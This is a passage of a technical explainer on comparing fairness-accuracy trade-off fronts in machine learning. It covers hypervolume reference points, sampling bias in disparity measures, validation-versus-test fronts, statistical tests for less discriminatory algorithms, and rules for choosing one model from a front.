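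Celik and colleagues set the reference point by adding 0.05 to the largest value of each objective across all methods on a dataset, so that every model is strictly better than the reference point. They then divide the hypervolume by the area of the box between the reference point and an ideal point with the lowest error and zero disparity. For the company, the ideal point is (0.14, 0) and the box has an area of 0.17 × 0.27 = 0.0459, so N scores 0.58 and M scores 0.40.

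The division does not affect the ranking, but the scores and the ranking depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose the company adds a third method whose only model invites all 1,000 applicants, with error 0.70 and disparity 0. The reference point moves to (0.75, 0.27). N's score rises to 0.67 and M's to 0.78, so M overtakes N although neither method has changed. Scores from different datasets are not comparable for the same reason. One version of Celik and colleagues' method scored 0.85 on the Adult census data and 0.57 on COMPAS, but the two boxes cover different ranges of error and disparity.

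Sakata and Fukuchi normalise each objective so that the best undominated value from any method or run is 0 and the worst is 1. They place the reference point 1/(n − 1) beyond the worst values, where n is the largest number of models on any front. Their methods produce up to ten models each, so this distance is at least 1/9.

This margin is used so that n models evenly spaced along a straight front all contribute equally to the hypervolume. Neighbours are 1/(n − 1) apart on each objective, so each inner model contributes a square with sides of that length. With this margin, each end model contributes a square of the same size.

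On a curved or uneven front, this balance no longer holds, and the result depends on n. If M and N are the only methods, the longest front has two models and the margin is the full observed range. The reference point is then (0.38, 0.42) in the original units, and M leads by 0.0720 to 0.0714. If the margin is 1/9 instead, N leads comfortably. With a margin of at least 1/9 on each side, a perfect model would score 1.23 or more, so the 0.82 that their method achieves on a dataset of celebrity faces does not mean that it covers 82% of the box.

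Sakata and Fukuchi tried 30 margins between 1/80 and 1/2 to check how much their rankings depend on the margin. The rankings stayed the same on two of four datasets and changed slightly on the other two. This is good evidence that the exact margin was not decisive, but it doesn't show what would happen with much more distant reference points, such as the worst possible values.

### Inverted hypervolume

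A method's dominated models don't affect its ordinary hypervolume. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add a second score, the inverted hypervolume, which measures the area between the dominated models and a reference point at the best corner. A smaller area is better. If a method produces B and D, only D is dominated, and the box between (0, 0) and D has an area of 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019.

With the reference point at (0, 0), the rule that invites everyone would add nothing to the hypervolume, because its disparity is 0 and its box has no height. Sakata and Fukuchi place the reference point slightly beyond the best values, so such a model adds some hypervolume, though less than its error of 0.70 might suggest.

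Hypervolume and inverted hypervolume can rank methods differently. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces, an earlier method called FairBiNN had a higher hypervolume than the method of Sakata and Fukuchi (0.888 compared with 0.858), which means it offered a better selection of good models. It also had a higher inverted hypervolume (0.258 compared with 0.101), which means its worst models were worse.

How much the dominated models matter depends on how the company will use the method. If it tests every model and picks one, it can discard the dominated models without loss, and the inverted hypervolume is irrelevant. But if it expects to change the fairness setting of a deployed system whenever regulations change, without testing each setting again, it might choose a setting that gives a dominated model. Sakata and Fukuchi designed their method for the second situation.

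### What a review of software engineering found

Software engineers had similar problems with reference points before these fairness papers appeared. Li and colleagues searched the literature from 2009 to 2019, found 717 papers and examined 95 studies in detail. Of these, 48 used hypervolume, and they chose the reference point as follows:

| Reference point | Studies |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 23 |
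| Worst value of each objective among all solutions found | 10 |
| Worst value of each objective on the combined front (the nadir point) | 9 |
| Limits of the problem itself | 6 |

Nearly half of the studies omitted a number that can determine the ranking. In 25 of the 48 studies, the researchers also did not say which aspect of quality they wanted hypervolume to measure.

Li and colleagues warn that a reference point set at the worst values found or at the limits of the problem may lie far from the front and give too much weight to extreme solutions. If the reference point is the nadir point, an extreme solution may instead contribute nothing to the hypervolume. For A, B and C, the nadir point is (0.26, 0.22). A's box then has no height and C's has no width, so M's hypervolume is 0 and N's is 0.0126. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that M is worthless, although it contains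 both the most accurate model and the fairest.

The review also found that researchers rarely removed trivial solutions before calculating a score. In software testing, running no tests is a trivial solution that uses no resources but checks none of the code. Similarly, K has no disparity but finds no suitable applicants. Studies of product configuration often treated the correctness of a product as one objective among several, so a faulty product could improve the score by being cheap, even though no customer could use it.

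### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to decide on limits before training the models, remove the models that violate them, and use the limits as the reference point. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a software product that must support at least 1,500 simultaneous users and ideally 3,000, at low cost. The two sets of designs, written as (cost, users), are:

| Set | Designs | Hypervolume without the requirements | With the requirements |
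|---|---|---|---|
| First | (750, 1,500), (1,000, 2,000), (1,500, 3,000) | 4,375,000 | 4,375,000 |
| Second | (500, 1,000), (1,250, 2,500), (2,000, 4,000) | 4,625,000 | 3,375,000 |

The second set leads at first because its designs cover a wider range. The requirements exclude its cheapest design, which supports too few users. Its largest design supports 4,000 users but is counted as supporting 3,000, because capacity above that has no value. With these changes, the first set has a clear lead.

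The company could treat disparity in the same way. Suppose it regards every disparity up to 0.05 as equally acceptable and raises lower values to 0.05. K becomes (0.30, 0.05) and C becomes (0.26, 0.05), so C now dominates K. With the reference point at (1, 1), M has a hypervolume of 0.7966 and N with K has 0.7846, so the trivial model no longer reverses the ranking. The drawback is that C gets no credit for reducing disparity below 0.05.

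**Weighted hypervolume** is more flexible than a single cutoff. Every point (x, y) gets a weight w(x, y), and the score is the total weight of the points that a set S weakly dominates:

H_w(S) = ∫ w(x, y) dx dy, over all points that S weakly dominates

Ordinary hypervolume has a weight of 1 up to the reference point and 0 beyond it. Taking the square root of disparity y is equivalent to a weight of 1 / (2√y). If the weight is positive everywhere up to a reference point worse than all the models, a better set still has a higher score, and the proof is the same as for ordinary hypervolume. If the weight is zero in some places, a better set can tie with a worse one but never score lower.

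The company could give more weight to the limits it is most likely to face. Suppose it keeps the reference point (1, 1) but gives extra weight to pairs with an error limit of at most 0.30 and a disparity limit of at most 0.25. N leads by 0.0093 inside that box and M leads by 0.0552 over the whole square, so N overtakes M once the pairs inside the box count about seven times as much as the others.

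Li and colleagues caution that it is hard to construct a weight function that matches someone's preferences. Even a person who knows exactly how much each objective matters cannot use those numbers directly as weights, because the weights apply to regions of the plot rather than to the objectives. It is probably easier to ask which limits a regulator or client might set.

A researcher who doesn't know what limits apply can report the ranking at several reference points. For two short fronts, calculating where the ranking changes is better still, as with the condition 2r₁ + r₂ > 1.16. A reader who would accept an error of up to 0.30 and a disparity of up to 0.50 can then see that N leads, because 2 × 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.10, which is below 1.16.

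### Can any score avoid a preference?

A defender of hypervolume can reply that these reversals are unavoidable. M suits a company that needs very low error or very low disparity, and N suits one that wants a balance, so any score that ranks the two must favor one company's preference over the other's. Li and colleagues make this argument about quality measures in general. Dominance relies on the weakest assumption about preferences and leaves many sets unranked, so a measure that ranks them must rely on a stronger assumption, which some people will not share. On this view, the reference point is useful because researchers can use it to state their assumption. For someone who prefers extreme solutions, Li and colleagues suggest a distant point, such as one that doubles the range of the front. For someone with no clear preference, they report no agreed rule, although a margin of a tenth of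 the range is common.

The defence is convincing when the reference point comes from limits that someone actually has. It is much weaker when a formula derives the point from the observed models, because adding a poor model changes the assumption. It fails when a study does not report the point.

Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, are more critical. They call the reference point arbitrary and the freedom to choose it "often unwanted", and note that hypervolumes are very hard to compare when the point keeps changing. But they do not reject the measure, and they prove a link between it and the approximation ratio, which measures how well a set approximates the whole front. On straight fronts and one class of curved fronts, a set of a given size that includes both ends and has the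 largest possible hypervolume also has the best approximation ratio.

The approximation ratio needs no reference point. It is the smallest factor by which a set must improve all its values to weakly dominate every point of the front. Additive epsilon is similar, but it subtracts an amount instead of multiplying by a factor. Friedrich and colleagues recommend the approximation ratio because it is comparable between problems and between sets of different sizes.

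It does not remove the need for a preference, though. With {A, B, C} as the front and accuracy and 1 − disparity as the objectives to maximise, M's ratio is 0.83 / 0.74 ≈ 1.12 and N's is 0.98 / 0.92 ≈ 1.07, so N is closer to the front. With error and disparity as the objectives to minimise, M's ratio is 0.26 / 0.17 ≈ 1.53 and N's is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, so M is closer. The company would still have to decide whether a disparity of 0.08 is nearly as good as 0.02 or four times as bad.

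## Sampling error in fronts and hypervolumes

The comparisons so far treated each model's error and disparity as exact, but researchers estimate both from a limited number of people. The resulting sampling error tends to make a single model's measured disparity too high, especially if a group is small. It also tends to make the best results among many models look better than they are. Either bias can change which models are on a front and which method has the larger hypervolume.

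### Why small groups show gaps that do not exist

Suppose a model selects 30% of the people in each of two groups, so its true demographic parity difference is 0. A researcher tests it on 100 people from each group and finds selection rates of 0.33 and 0.27. A different sample might have given 0.27 and 0.33. The measured disparity is 0.06 in both cases because it is the absolute difference between the rates, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

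The average measured disparity follows in three steps:

1. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046.
2. The standard deviation of the difference between the two rates is √2 times as large, about 0.065.
3. The average size of a normally distributed difference with a mean of 0 is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, which here is about 0.05.

The bias is smaller in larger groups and for models with a larger true disparity. For selection rates around 0.3, the averages are:

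| True disparity | Average measured disparity, groups of 100 | Average measured disparity, groups of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| 0.08 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 0.22 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

With groups of 100, a model with no true disparity and one with a true disparity of 0.02 are hard to tell apart by measured disparity. The constant predictor K is an exception because its measured disparity is 0 in every sample. A small test set therefore gives trivial models an advantage at the fair end of the front.

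The bias depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the company tests a perfectly equal model on 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, the average measured disparity is 0.039, compared with 0.023 for two groups of 500. The bias is also larger for true positive rates, which depend only on the suitable applicants. A sample of 100 from each of the company's groups contains about 40 suitable people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. If the model selects 70% of the suitable people in both groups, the average measured gap is 0.10. Adding groups also increases the bias, because the highest and lowest measured rates move further apart. With ten groups of 100 and a true selection rate of 0.3 in each, the highest measured rate exceeds the lowest by about 0.14 on average.

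Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the highest-minus-lowest difference that Fairlearn uses. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six were too high on average. For the variance of the groups' rates, the bias is exactly the average sampling variance of those rates, so a researcher can estimate it and subtract it. With two groups, this amounts to

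corrected squared gap = measured gap² − sampling variance of the gap

If the measured rates are 0.34 and 0.26 in groups of 100, the corrected squared gap is 0.0064 − 0.0042 = 0.0022, so the corrected gap is about 0.047 instead of 0.08. For rates of 0.33 and 0.27, the corrected squared gap is slightly negative, and Lum and colleagues would set it to 0.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. A common way to calculate them is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the disparity in each. Every new sample adds chance variation to the variation already in the data, so the researcher has to subtract roughly twice the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people and counted how many 95% intervals contained the true variance:

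| True rates in the groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

They also trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared true positive rates across eight age groups and five racial groups. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by both age and race, but the intervals with two corrections included zero. Some groups had too few people to tell whether the model treats the groups equally.

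Small samples also make disparity estimates less stable. In experiments in *Access Denied* (2025), cutting an audit sample by 70% reduced the share of estimates inside the original 95% confidence interval from 100% to 68%. The range of estimates widened markedly below 1,000 people. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes a test called MATCH to check whether a small group's score could be due to chance.

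### Why the best of many models looks too good

Suppose the company trains 100 models that are as good as B, each with a true error of 0.17 and a true disparity of 0.08. It tests them on 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. The standard deviation of a measured error is √(0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012, and the lowest of 100 independent measurements is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value. The lowest measured error is therefore about 0.14, the same as A's. The standard deviation of a measured disparity is about 0.029, so the lowest measured disparity is about 0.01, lower than C's.

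Suppose the model with the lowest measured error has a measured disparity of 0.08, and the model with the lowest measured disparity has a measured error of 0.17. These two models alone have a hypervolume of 0.85 from the reference point (1, 1). But the company's models are all equally good, so the true front is a single point with a hypervolume of 0.76. The company would wrongly believe that its models offer a wider and better choice than A, B and C together, which have a hypervolume of 0.83.

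This example overstates the effect because models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so their measured errors rise and fall together. The bias is largest when a researcher uses a small sample to compare many models that behave differently.

Selecting on the test data may therefore favour one method over another even if both produce the same number of models. Saini and colleagues, for example, used test data to choose each front, with datasets as small as 303 records. Forests trained with different evolved weights probably vary more than forests that differ only in their random seed, so selecting the best of them on test data would inflate their results more. This inflation may explain some of the measured advantage of evolved weights. Repeating the experiment on 20 splits makes the average more stable but does not remove the bias, which is present in every split.

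### When a validation front meets test data

With a single objective, the researcher can easily remedy this by picking the model with the lowest error on validation data and reporting its error on test data, which had no influence on the choice. With two objectives, the researcher picks a whole front of models on the validation data. Chance affects the two datasets differently, so one of the chosen models may dominate another on the test data.

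Suppose D is at (0.16, 0.10) on the company's validation data and the other models are at their usual values. A, B, C and D are all undominated, so the company keeps all four. On the test data, D is at (0.19, 0.10) and B dominates it. Feurer and colleagues also describe a milder case, where all the models remain undominated but their order along the front changes. Someone who chose the most accurate model on the validation data might then find that another is more accurate on the test data.

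The company could drop D and calculate the hypervolume of A, B and C. Ordinary hypervolume does this automatically. Feurer and colleagues see two problems with this:

- It overstates what a user would get. A user who relies on the validation results might choose D, and would not know that it should have been dropped.
- It rewards methods for returning as many models as possible, since the test data then select the best ones.

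Their solution is to calculate two fronts from the models chosen on validation data:

| Term | Definition | In the example | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic front | Chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on test data | A, B, C | 0.8314 |
| Pessimistic front | Chosen models that dominate no other chosen model on test data | A, C, D | 0.8272 |
| Approximation gap | Optimistic minus pessimistic hypervolume | | 0.0042 |

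The optimistic front represents a user who always avoids dominated models, while the pessimistic front represents one who always picks the worse model when one dominates another. B is not on the pessimistic front because it dominates D.

Feurer and colleagues tried this on German credit data with 1,000 records, of which they used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They searched at random for good settings of a random forest and a linear model. The objectives were precision, the share of selected people who are truly positive, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. They left fairness to future work. The hypervolumes were:

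| Settings tried | Forest: validation | Forest: pessimistic | Forest: optimistic | Linear: validation | Linear: pessimistic | Linear: optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.565 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.572 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.564 | 0.592 |

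The validation hypervolume cannot fall as the search continues, but the forest's pessimistic hypervolume on test data fell from 0.606 to 0.572 as the search grew from 200 to 500 settings. The longer search added models that looked good only on the validation data. At 500 settings, the approximation gap was 0.066, about a tenth of the optimistic hypervolume.

One method clearly has the larger hypervolume if its pessimistic value exceeds the other's optimistic value. By this rule, the linear model was ahead at 50 settings, the forest was ahead at 200, and neither was ahead at 500. Feurer and colleagues write that no conclusion was possible at 100 settings, but by their figures the forest was ahead there too (0.597 against 0.580). Even at 200 settings, the forest's front did not dominate the linear model's, so the two methods were still incomparable.

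The approximation gap does not detect some forms of overfitting. If a method returns a single model, the optimistic and pessimistic fronts are the same and the gap is 0, however much worse the model does on test data. The gap is also 0 if every model gets worse by the same amount. Comparing validation and test hypervolumes reveals both problems. The two fronts also come from a single test set of 200 people, so they have sampling error, which the protocol does not measure.

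### Confidence intervals for the trade-off curve

Taufiq and colleagues plotted the trade-off between accuracy and disparity for one trained network on two different test splits of COMPAS. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve showed more disparity than the other. If the curves had come from two methods, a researcher might have concluded that one method was better. To avoid such mistakes, they calculate confidence intervals for the lowest disparity that any model in the class could reach at a given accuracy. The upper limit comes from four steps:

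1. Train the network, which gives a model for any weight on disparity.
2. Choose a model and measure its accuracy and disparity on calibration data, which played no part in training.
3. Calculate a lower limit L for its true accuracy and an upper limit U for its true disparity, each with 97.5% confidence.
4. Conclude with 95% confidence that the lowest possible disparity at an accuracy of L or more is at most U.

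The last step works because, if both limits hold, the chosen model has an accuracy of at least L and a disparity of at most U. The best model in the class must do at least as well, so the upper limit is valid even if the network is poorly trained. Poor training may, however, make the limit too high to be useful.

The margins can be wide. Suppose the company measures B on 1,000 calibration applicants. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size, gives accuracy a margin of

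√(ln 40 / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043

so L is 0.83 − 0.043 ≈ 0.79. For disparity, one version of the method pairs each person from group 1 with a random person from group 2 and averages the differences between their decisions. With 500 pairs, the margin is 0.12 and U is 0.20. If group 2 had only 100 people, there would be only 100 pairs and the margin would be 0.27. Normal approximations give much narrower limits for the 500 pairs, with an accuracy of about 0.81 and a disparity of about 0.14, but they are reliable only in large samples.

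The lower limit is harder to justify. A model may have more disparity than necessary, so a lower limit on its disparity is not a lower limit on the lowest possible disparity. The researcher has to subtract the model's unnecessary disparity, which is unknown. Taufiq and colleagues train a few more models separately and, if any of them does better than the network's curve, lower the limit by the largest difference. In their experiments, two extra models were usually enough, and the extra models changed only 2 of the 12 curves. This is reasonable evidence that the network was close to the best of the models they tried, but a model nobody trained could still be better.

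The limits allow three verdicts on another method's model:

| Position of the model | Verdict | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper limit | Suboptimal | Another model is probably at least as accurate and has less disparity |
| Between the limits | Permissible | Sampling error could explain the distance from the best curve |
| Below the lower limit | Unlikely | The result is probably due to chance, or the lower limit is too high |

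Across four datasets of tables, images and text, 45% of the models from an adversarial method were suboptimal, compared with 35% for a postprocessing method, 21% for a method that constrains training and 3% for one based on density estimates. The postprocessing result seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's finding that postprocessing was enough, but they used a different postprocessing method, tested only tabular data and started from the most accurate of 1,000 models.

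The 95% guarantee applies to one point on the curve at a time, so a researcher who checks 40 models could expect up to two false verdicts. Chance could therefore explain a share of 3%, but not 45%. In their main results, Taufiq and colleagues also treat each competing model's measured values as exact, but they found similar results when they repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those values.

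Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the limit for all decision rules instead of one class of models. They need only each person's group and the probability p that the person is truly positive. Without a fairness constraint, the lowest possible error is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. With a constraint, the best thresholds depend on quantities such as the groups' shares of the population. They therefore estimate the thresholds on one part of the data and measure the resulting error and disparity on another. On the Adult data, where p came from a logistic regression, their curve was still below those of all the fairness methods they compared. An overconfident model would make the curve look too good, because it pushes p towards 0 or 1 and so lowers the estimated error.

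### Testing whether a better model exists

Economists have developed statistical tests of whether a less discriminatory algorithm could be just as accurate, a question courts may ask in discrimination cases. The tests build on Liang and colleagues' fairness-accuracy frontier.

Liu and Molinari estimate the whole set of group errors that algorithms can reach. For any weights on the two groups' errors, an algorithm minimizes the weighted sum by choosing, for each combination of features, the decision with the lower expected weighted loss. An analyst can estimate these lower losses from a sample and average them to estimate the minimum. Because the set is convex, the minimums for all pairs of weights, including negative ones, describe it completely. Liu and Molinari prove that the estimation error is approximately normal in large samples, so they can attach significance levels to statements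 about the frontier.

One of their tests concerns a ban on using group identity. It multiplies two differences in group error:

(e₁ − e₂ at group 1's best point) × (e₁ − e₂ at group 2's best point)

In the earlier admission example, the product is (0.10 − 0.18) × (0.18 − 0.10) = −0.0064. A negative value means the inputs are strictly group-balanced, so a ban makes every point on the frontier worse. In the medical example, both best points are (0, 0.40), so the product is 0.16 and this argument against a ban does not apply. The test rejects the case for a ban only if the estimated product is further below zero than chance would explain. Other tests check whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier and how far it is from the fairest point.

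*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a single algorithm without estimating the frontier. The analyst searches the training data for a candidate that is more accurate for both groups and has a smaller gap, then checks on separate data whether the improvements are statistically significant. Because the result depends on how the data are split, the analyst repeats the process with several random splits and takes the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the median must be below 2.5%. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of producing a p-value that low, so the chance that at least half of the splits produce one is at most 5%.

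The median also makes it harder for an analyst to repeat the test and report only the most favourable result. Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital algorithm that enrolled patients in a care programme. They found that the hospital could make the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that the hospital could make it much more accurate without losing fairness. The test has an advantage in legal cases because it works under almost any restriction on the algorithm, such as a limit on the number of patients. If the test does not find an improvement, one may still exist.

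Sampling error also affects which model an organisation gets. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a linear model that must serve two groups. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, but has to estimate the best model for those weights from a sample. The estimated model's weighted sum of errors may be only slightly worse than the best model's, while one group's error is higher and the other's is lower, so the planner gets a different trade-off from the one intended.

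Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the planner already knows how the features are distributed, it should collect more data on the group with more weight and noisier outcomes. If it doesn't, and the features predict outcomes very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar amounts from each. They also prove a bound on the estimation error that holds along the entire frontier at once. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people in each group.

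More data of the same kind will not help if some people's outcomes are never recorded. Suppose the company learns whether applicants are suitable only after inviting them. Model A invites 290 of the 1,000, so the company sees its 65 false positives but none of its 75 false negatives. Without further assumptions, A's error could be anywhere between 0.065 and 0.775, though the company still knows A's selection rates exactly. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the available data can sometimes rule out that an algorithm is on the frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. In that case, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They can estimate the frontier itself if the features explain why some outcomes are missing.

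### What a sound report contains

Researchers reporting a front should state which data they used to train, select and test the models, and should use a separate set for each. Cruz and Hardt selected and tested on separate data. Any luck in the test results was more likely to help the 1,000 competing models than the one they had selected, which strengthens their conclusion. Saini and colleagues selected models on test data. Celik and colleagues counted how many of 25 models were undominated on test data, which resembles an optimistic front, although luck has less effect with 25 models than with 1,000. For a front chosen on validation data, the report should include both the optimistic and the pessimistic hypervolume.

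Repeated splits show how much the results depend on which people were in the test set. But twenty splits of 303 records reuse the same people, so the variation between splits can understate the uncertainty about results for future applicants.

Both objectives need confidence intervals, and a claim of dominance needs intervals for the differences between the two models. Suppose that B and D disagree on 100 of 1,000 test applicants, 50 in each group, and that B classifies 60 of them correctly and D the other 40. B's error is lower by 0.02, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.04. Its disparity is also lower by 0.02, but the interval is about −0.02 to 0.06, which includes zero, so the company cannot conclude that B dominates D. With 10,000 applicants and the same proportions, the intervals would be about 0.014 to 0.026 for error and 0.008 to 0.032 for disparity, and the company could conclude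 that B dominates D.

The report should also give the number of people in each group of the test set, not just the total. For equalized odds, it should split each group's count by true label, because a group of 500 may contain only 20 people whose true label is positive, and only those 20 count towards its true positive rate.

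## Choosing one model from a front

Dominance rules out D, but it doesn't help the company choose among the models on the front. Leaving aside the constant predictor K, the choice is between A (error 0.14, disparity 0.22), B (0.17, 0.08) and C (0.26, 0.02). Hypervolume doesn't help with this choice either, because it scores whole sets of models. Method M has the larger hypervolume from the reference point (1, 1), but only method N's model B meets limits of 0.20 on error and 0.10 on disparity. To choose a single model, the company has to decide how much it values accuracy and fairness.

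### Caps, floors and weights

Three simple rules can each lead to any of the three models, depending on a number that the company sets:

| Rule | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error under a cap on disparity | Cap of 0.22 or more | Cap from 0.08 to just under 0.22 | Cap from 0.02 to just under 0.08 |
| Lowest disparity above a floor on accuracy | Floor above 0.83, up to 0.86 | Floor above 0.74, up to 0.83 | Floor of 0.74 or less |
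| Lowest value of error + λ × disparity | λ below about 0.21 | λ between about 0.21 and 1.5 | λ above 1.5 |

A cap on disparity rules out every model above the limit, however accurate, and does not favor models that are further below it. This makes sense if a regulator or a client has set the limit. If the company has picked a round number, small changes to the cap can matter a great deal. Lowering it from 0.08 to 0.07 changes the choice from B to C, which makes 90 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

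A floor on accuracy reverses the priorities, because only disparity counts among the models that meet it. Raising the floor from 0.83 to 0.84 changes the choice from B to A and widens the gap in selection rates from 8 to 22 percentage points. Whoever sets the floor therefore has a lot of influence over how unequal the decisions will be, even though the floor applies only to accuracy.

To use weights, a company must state how many extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants it would accept to narrow the gap by one point. Moving from A to B adds 30 mistakes and narrows the gap by 14 points, or about 2 mistakes per point. Moving from B to C adds 90 mistakes and narrows the gap by 6 points, or 15 per point. B is therefore the right choice if the company's number is between 2 and 15. If it is above 20, the right choice under this rule is K, which invites nobody. Few companies would want that, which shows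 a weakness of the rule. It assumes that narrowing the gap from 2 points to 0 is worth as much as narrowing it from 22 to 20.

The exchange rate is also a useful check on the other two rules. If the company sets a cap of 0.05 and gets C, it can ask whether it would accept 15 extra mistakes for each point of disparity removed. If not, the cap is too strict.

### The sharpest bend

Some analysts choose the knee, the point where the front bends most sharply. Li and colleagues report that software engineers typically prefer knee points when balancing qualities such as response time and energy use, because saying how much each one matters is often too difficult. B is the knee of the company's front.

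The rule still involves a value judgement, because the scale chosen for the axes can determine which model is the knee. Suppose that another front consists of (0.10, 0.40), (0.12, 0.20), (0.20, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.08). If both axes have the same scale, the front turns by about 33 degrees at the second model and 46 degrees at the third, so the third is the knee. If the analyst stretches the error axis to five times its length, the angles become 49 and 13 degrees, and the second model is the knee. On the company's own front, B remains the knee however the axes are stretched.

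The rule also never selects either end of a front, so it would be a bad choice for a hospital that needs the most accurate diagnosis available.

### Letting the people affected choose

The company could instead ask the applicants, but they would not all want the same model. Suitable applicants in group 1 have a reason to prefer A, because the company would invite 155 of them with A and 137 with B. Those in group 2 have a reason to prefer B, because it would invite 81 of them with B and 70 with A. Deciding who takes part and how they settle disagreements would then be the value judgement.

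Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, propose that the people involved should see the possible trade-offs before anyone fixes a fairness requirement. They replace error and disparity with utilities, numbers that express how good or bad an outcome is for someone. Their framework has three parties:

| Party | What its utility measures | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
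| Decision maker | Its own goal | Interest earned minus losses on defaults |
| Decision subjects | The average benefit or harm to each group | The value of a loan to a borrower who can repay it |
| Social planner | How fairly the subjects' utilities are distributed | A regulator's assessment |

The plot shows the decision maker's utility on one axis and the social planner's on the other. The subjects' utilities count only towards the planner's utility. The planner may be egalitarian and minimise the differences between groups, or Rawlsian and maximise the utility of the worst-off group. An egalitarian planner can favour levelling down, which reduces the differences by making better-off groups worse off without helping the others.

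On a German credit dataset, a lender with separate rules for each group could do nearly as well as possible by the Rawlsian standard and keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but it had to give up more than a quarter of that maximum to remove all inequality by the egalitarian standard. Gupta and colleagues conclude that imposing a fairness constraint before looking at the trade-offs can be misleading. Their results on the same dataset also support plotting utilities, because rules on the front for accuracy and equal opportunity covered only a small part of the utility plot, and other rules often dominated them there.

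If a company sees the front before setting limits, it could propose a cap of 0.22 because it already prefers A, and present the cap as a principle. Setting limits in advance prevents this, but the company might then choose a cap of 0.07 without knowing that a cap of 0.08 would avoid 90 mistakes. The joint decision that Gupta and colleagues recommend reduces the first risk if the other parties can actually refuse.

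### Fairness gain at equal performance

To compare kinds of decision rule, Gupta and colleagues use two scores. The first is normalised hypervolume, the share of the box between the reference point and an ideal point that a front covers. They describe it as the amount of room for negotiation. The second is the fairness gain of one class of rules over another at the same performance u:

gain(u) = best fairness of the second class at u − best fairness of the first class at u

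For a company with a fixed error limit, the gain shows whether M or N is better at that limit, which hypervolume does not. In the company's example, lower disparity is better, so N's gain over M is M's lowest disparity within the limit minus N's. With an error limit of 0.20, the gain is 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14. With a limit of 0.26, M can use C, and the gain is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gains by their area over the range of performance that both classes cover. This area depends on where the range ends, just as hypervolume depends on the reference point. For error limits between 0.17 and 0.30, the area is 0.09 × 0.14 − 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0102, in favour of N. If the range extends to 1, the area is −0.0318, in favour of M. The gain at one chosen limit, or a plot of the gain at every limit, is more useful than the area.

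### What the experiments found

The experiments compare fixed thresholds with randomised rules, under which a person's chance of a positive decision rises gradually with their score. Each kind of rule comes in a shared version, which is the same for everyone, and a group-specific version. Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network on each of five datasets, selected the undominated rules on the training data and measured them on test data. The normalised hypervolumes with an egalitarian planner were:

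| Dataset | Shared, fixed | Shared, randomised | Group-specific, fixed | Group-specific, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| MIMIC-III (sepsis patients) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Randomised rules did at least as well as fixed ones in every row, but using group membership made a bigger difference. On all five datasets, fixed group-specific thresholds had a much larger hypervolume than randomised shared rules. A lender that is not allowed to use group membership therefore loses most of the room for negotiation, and randomising recovers only part of it.

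With a Rawlsian planner, randomising the rules changed no hypervolume by more than 0.02. Gupta and colleagues write that randomised rules brought fairness gains on all datasets, but their detailed results support this only for the egalitarian planner with group-specific rules. The gains on test data round to zero for shared rules on German Credit and MIMIC-III, and for every Rawlsian comparison.

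This pattern mostly agrees with their theory. Under an egalitarian planner, randomness expands the front if the decision maker gains much more from a successful positive decision than it loses from a failed one. Under a Rawlsian planner, the interests of the decision maker and at least one group must also conflict. The gains for group-specific rules do not contradict the theorem of Wilms and Heitz that the best rules are thresholds. That theorem also allows upper thresholds, which the fixed rules in these experiments did not include, and it assumes that the true probabilities are known.

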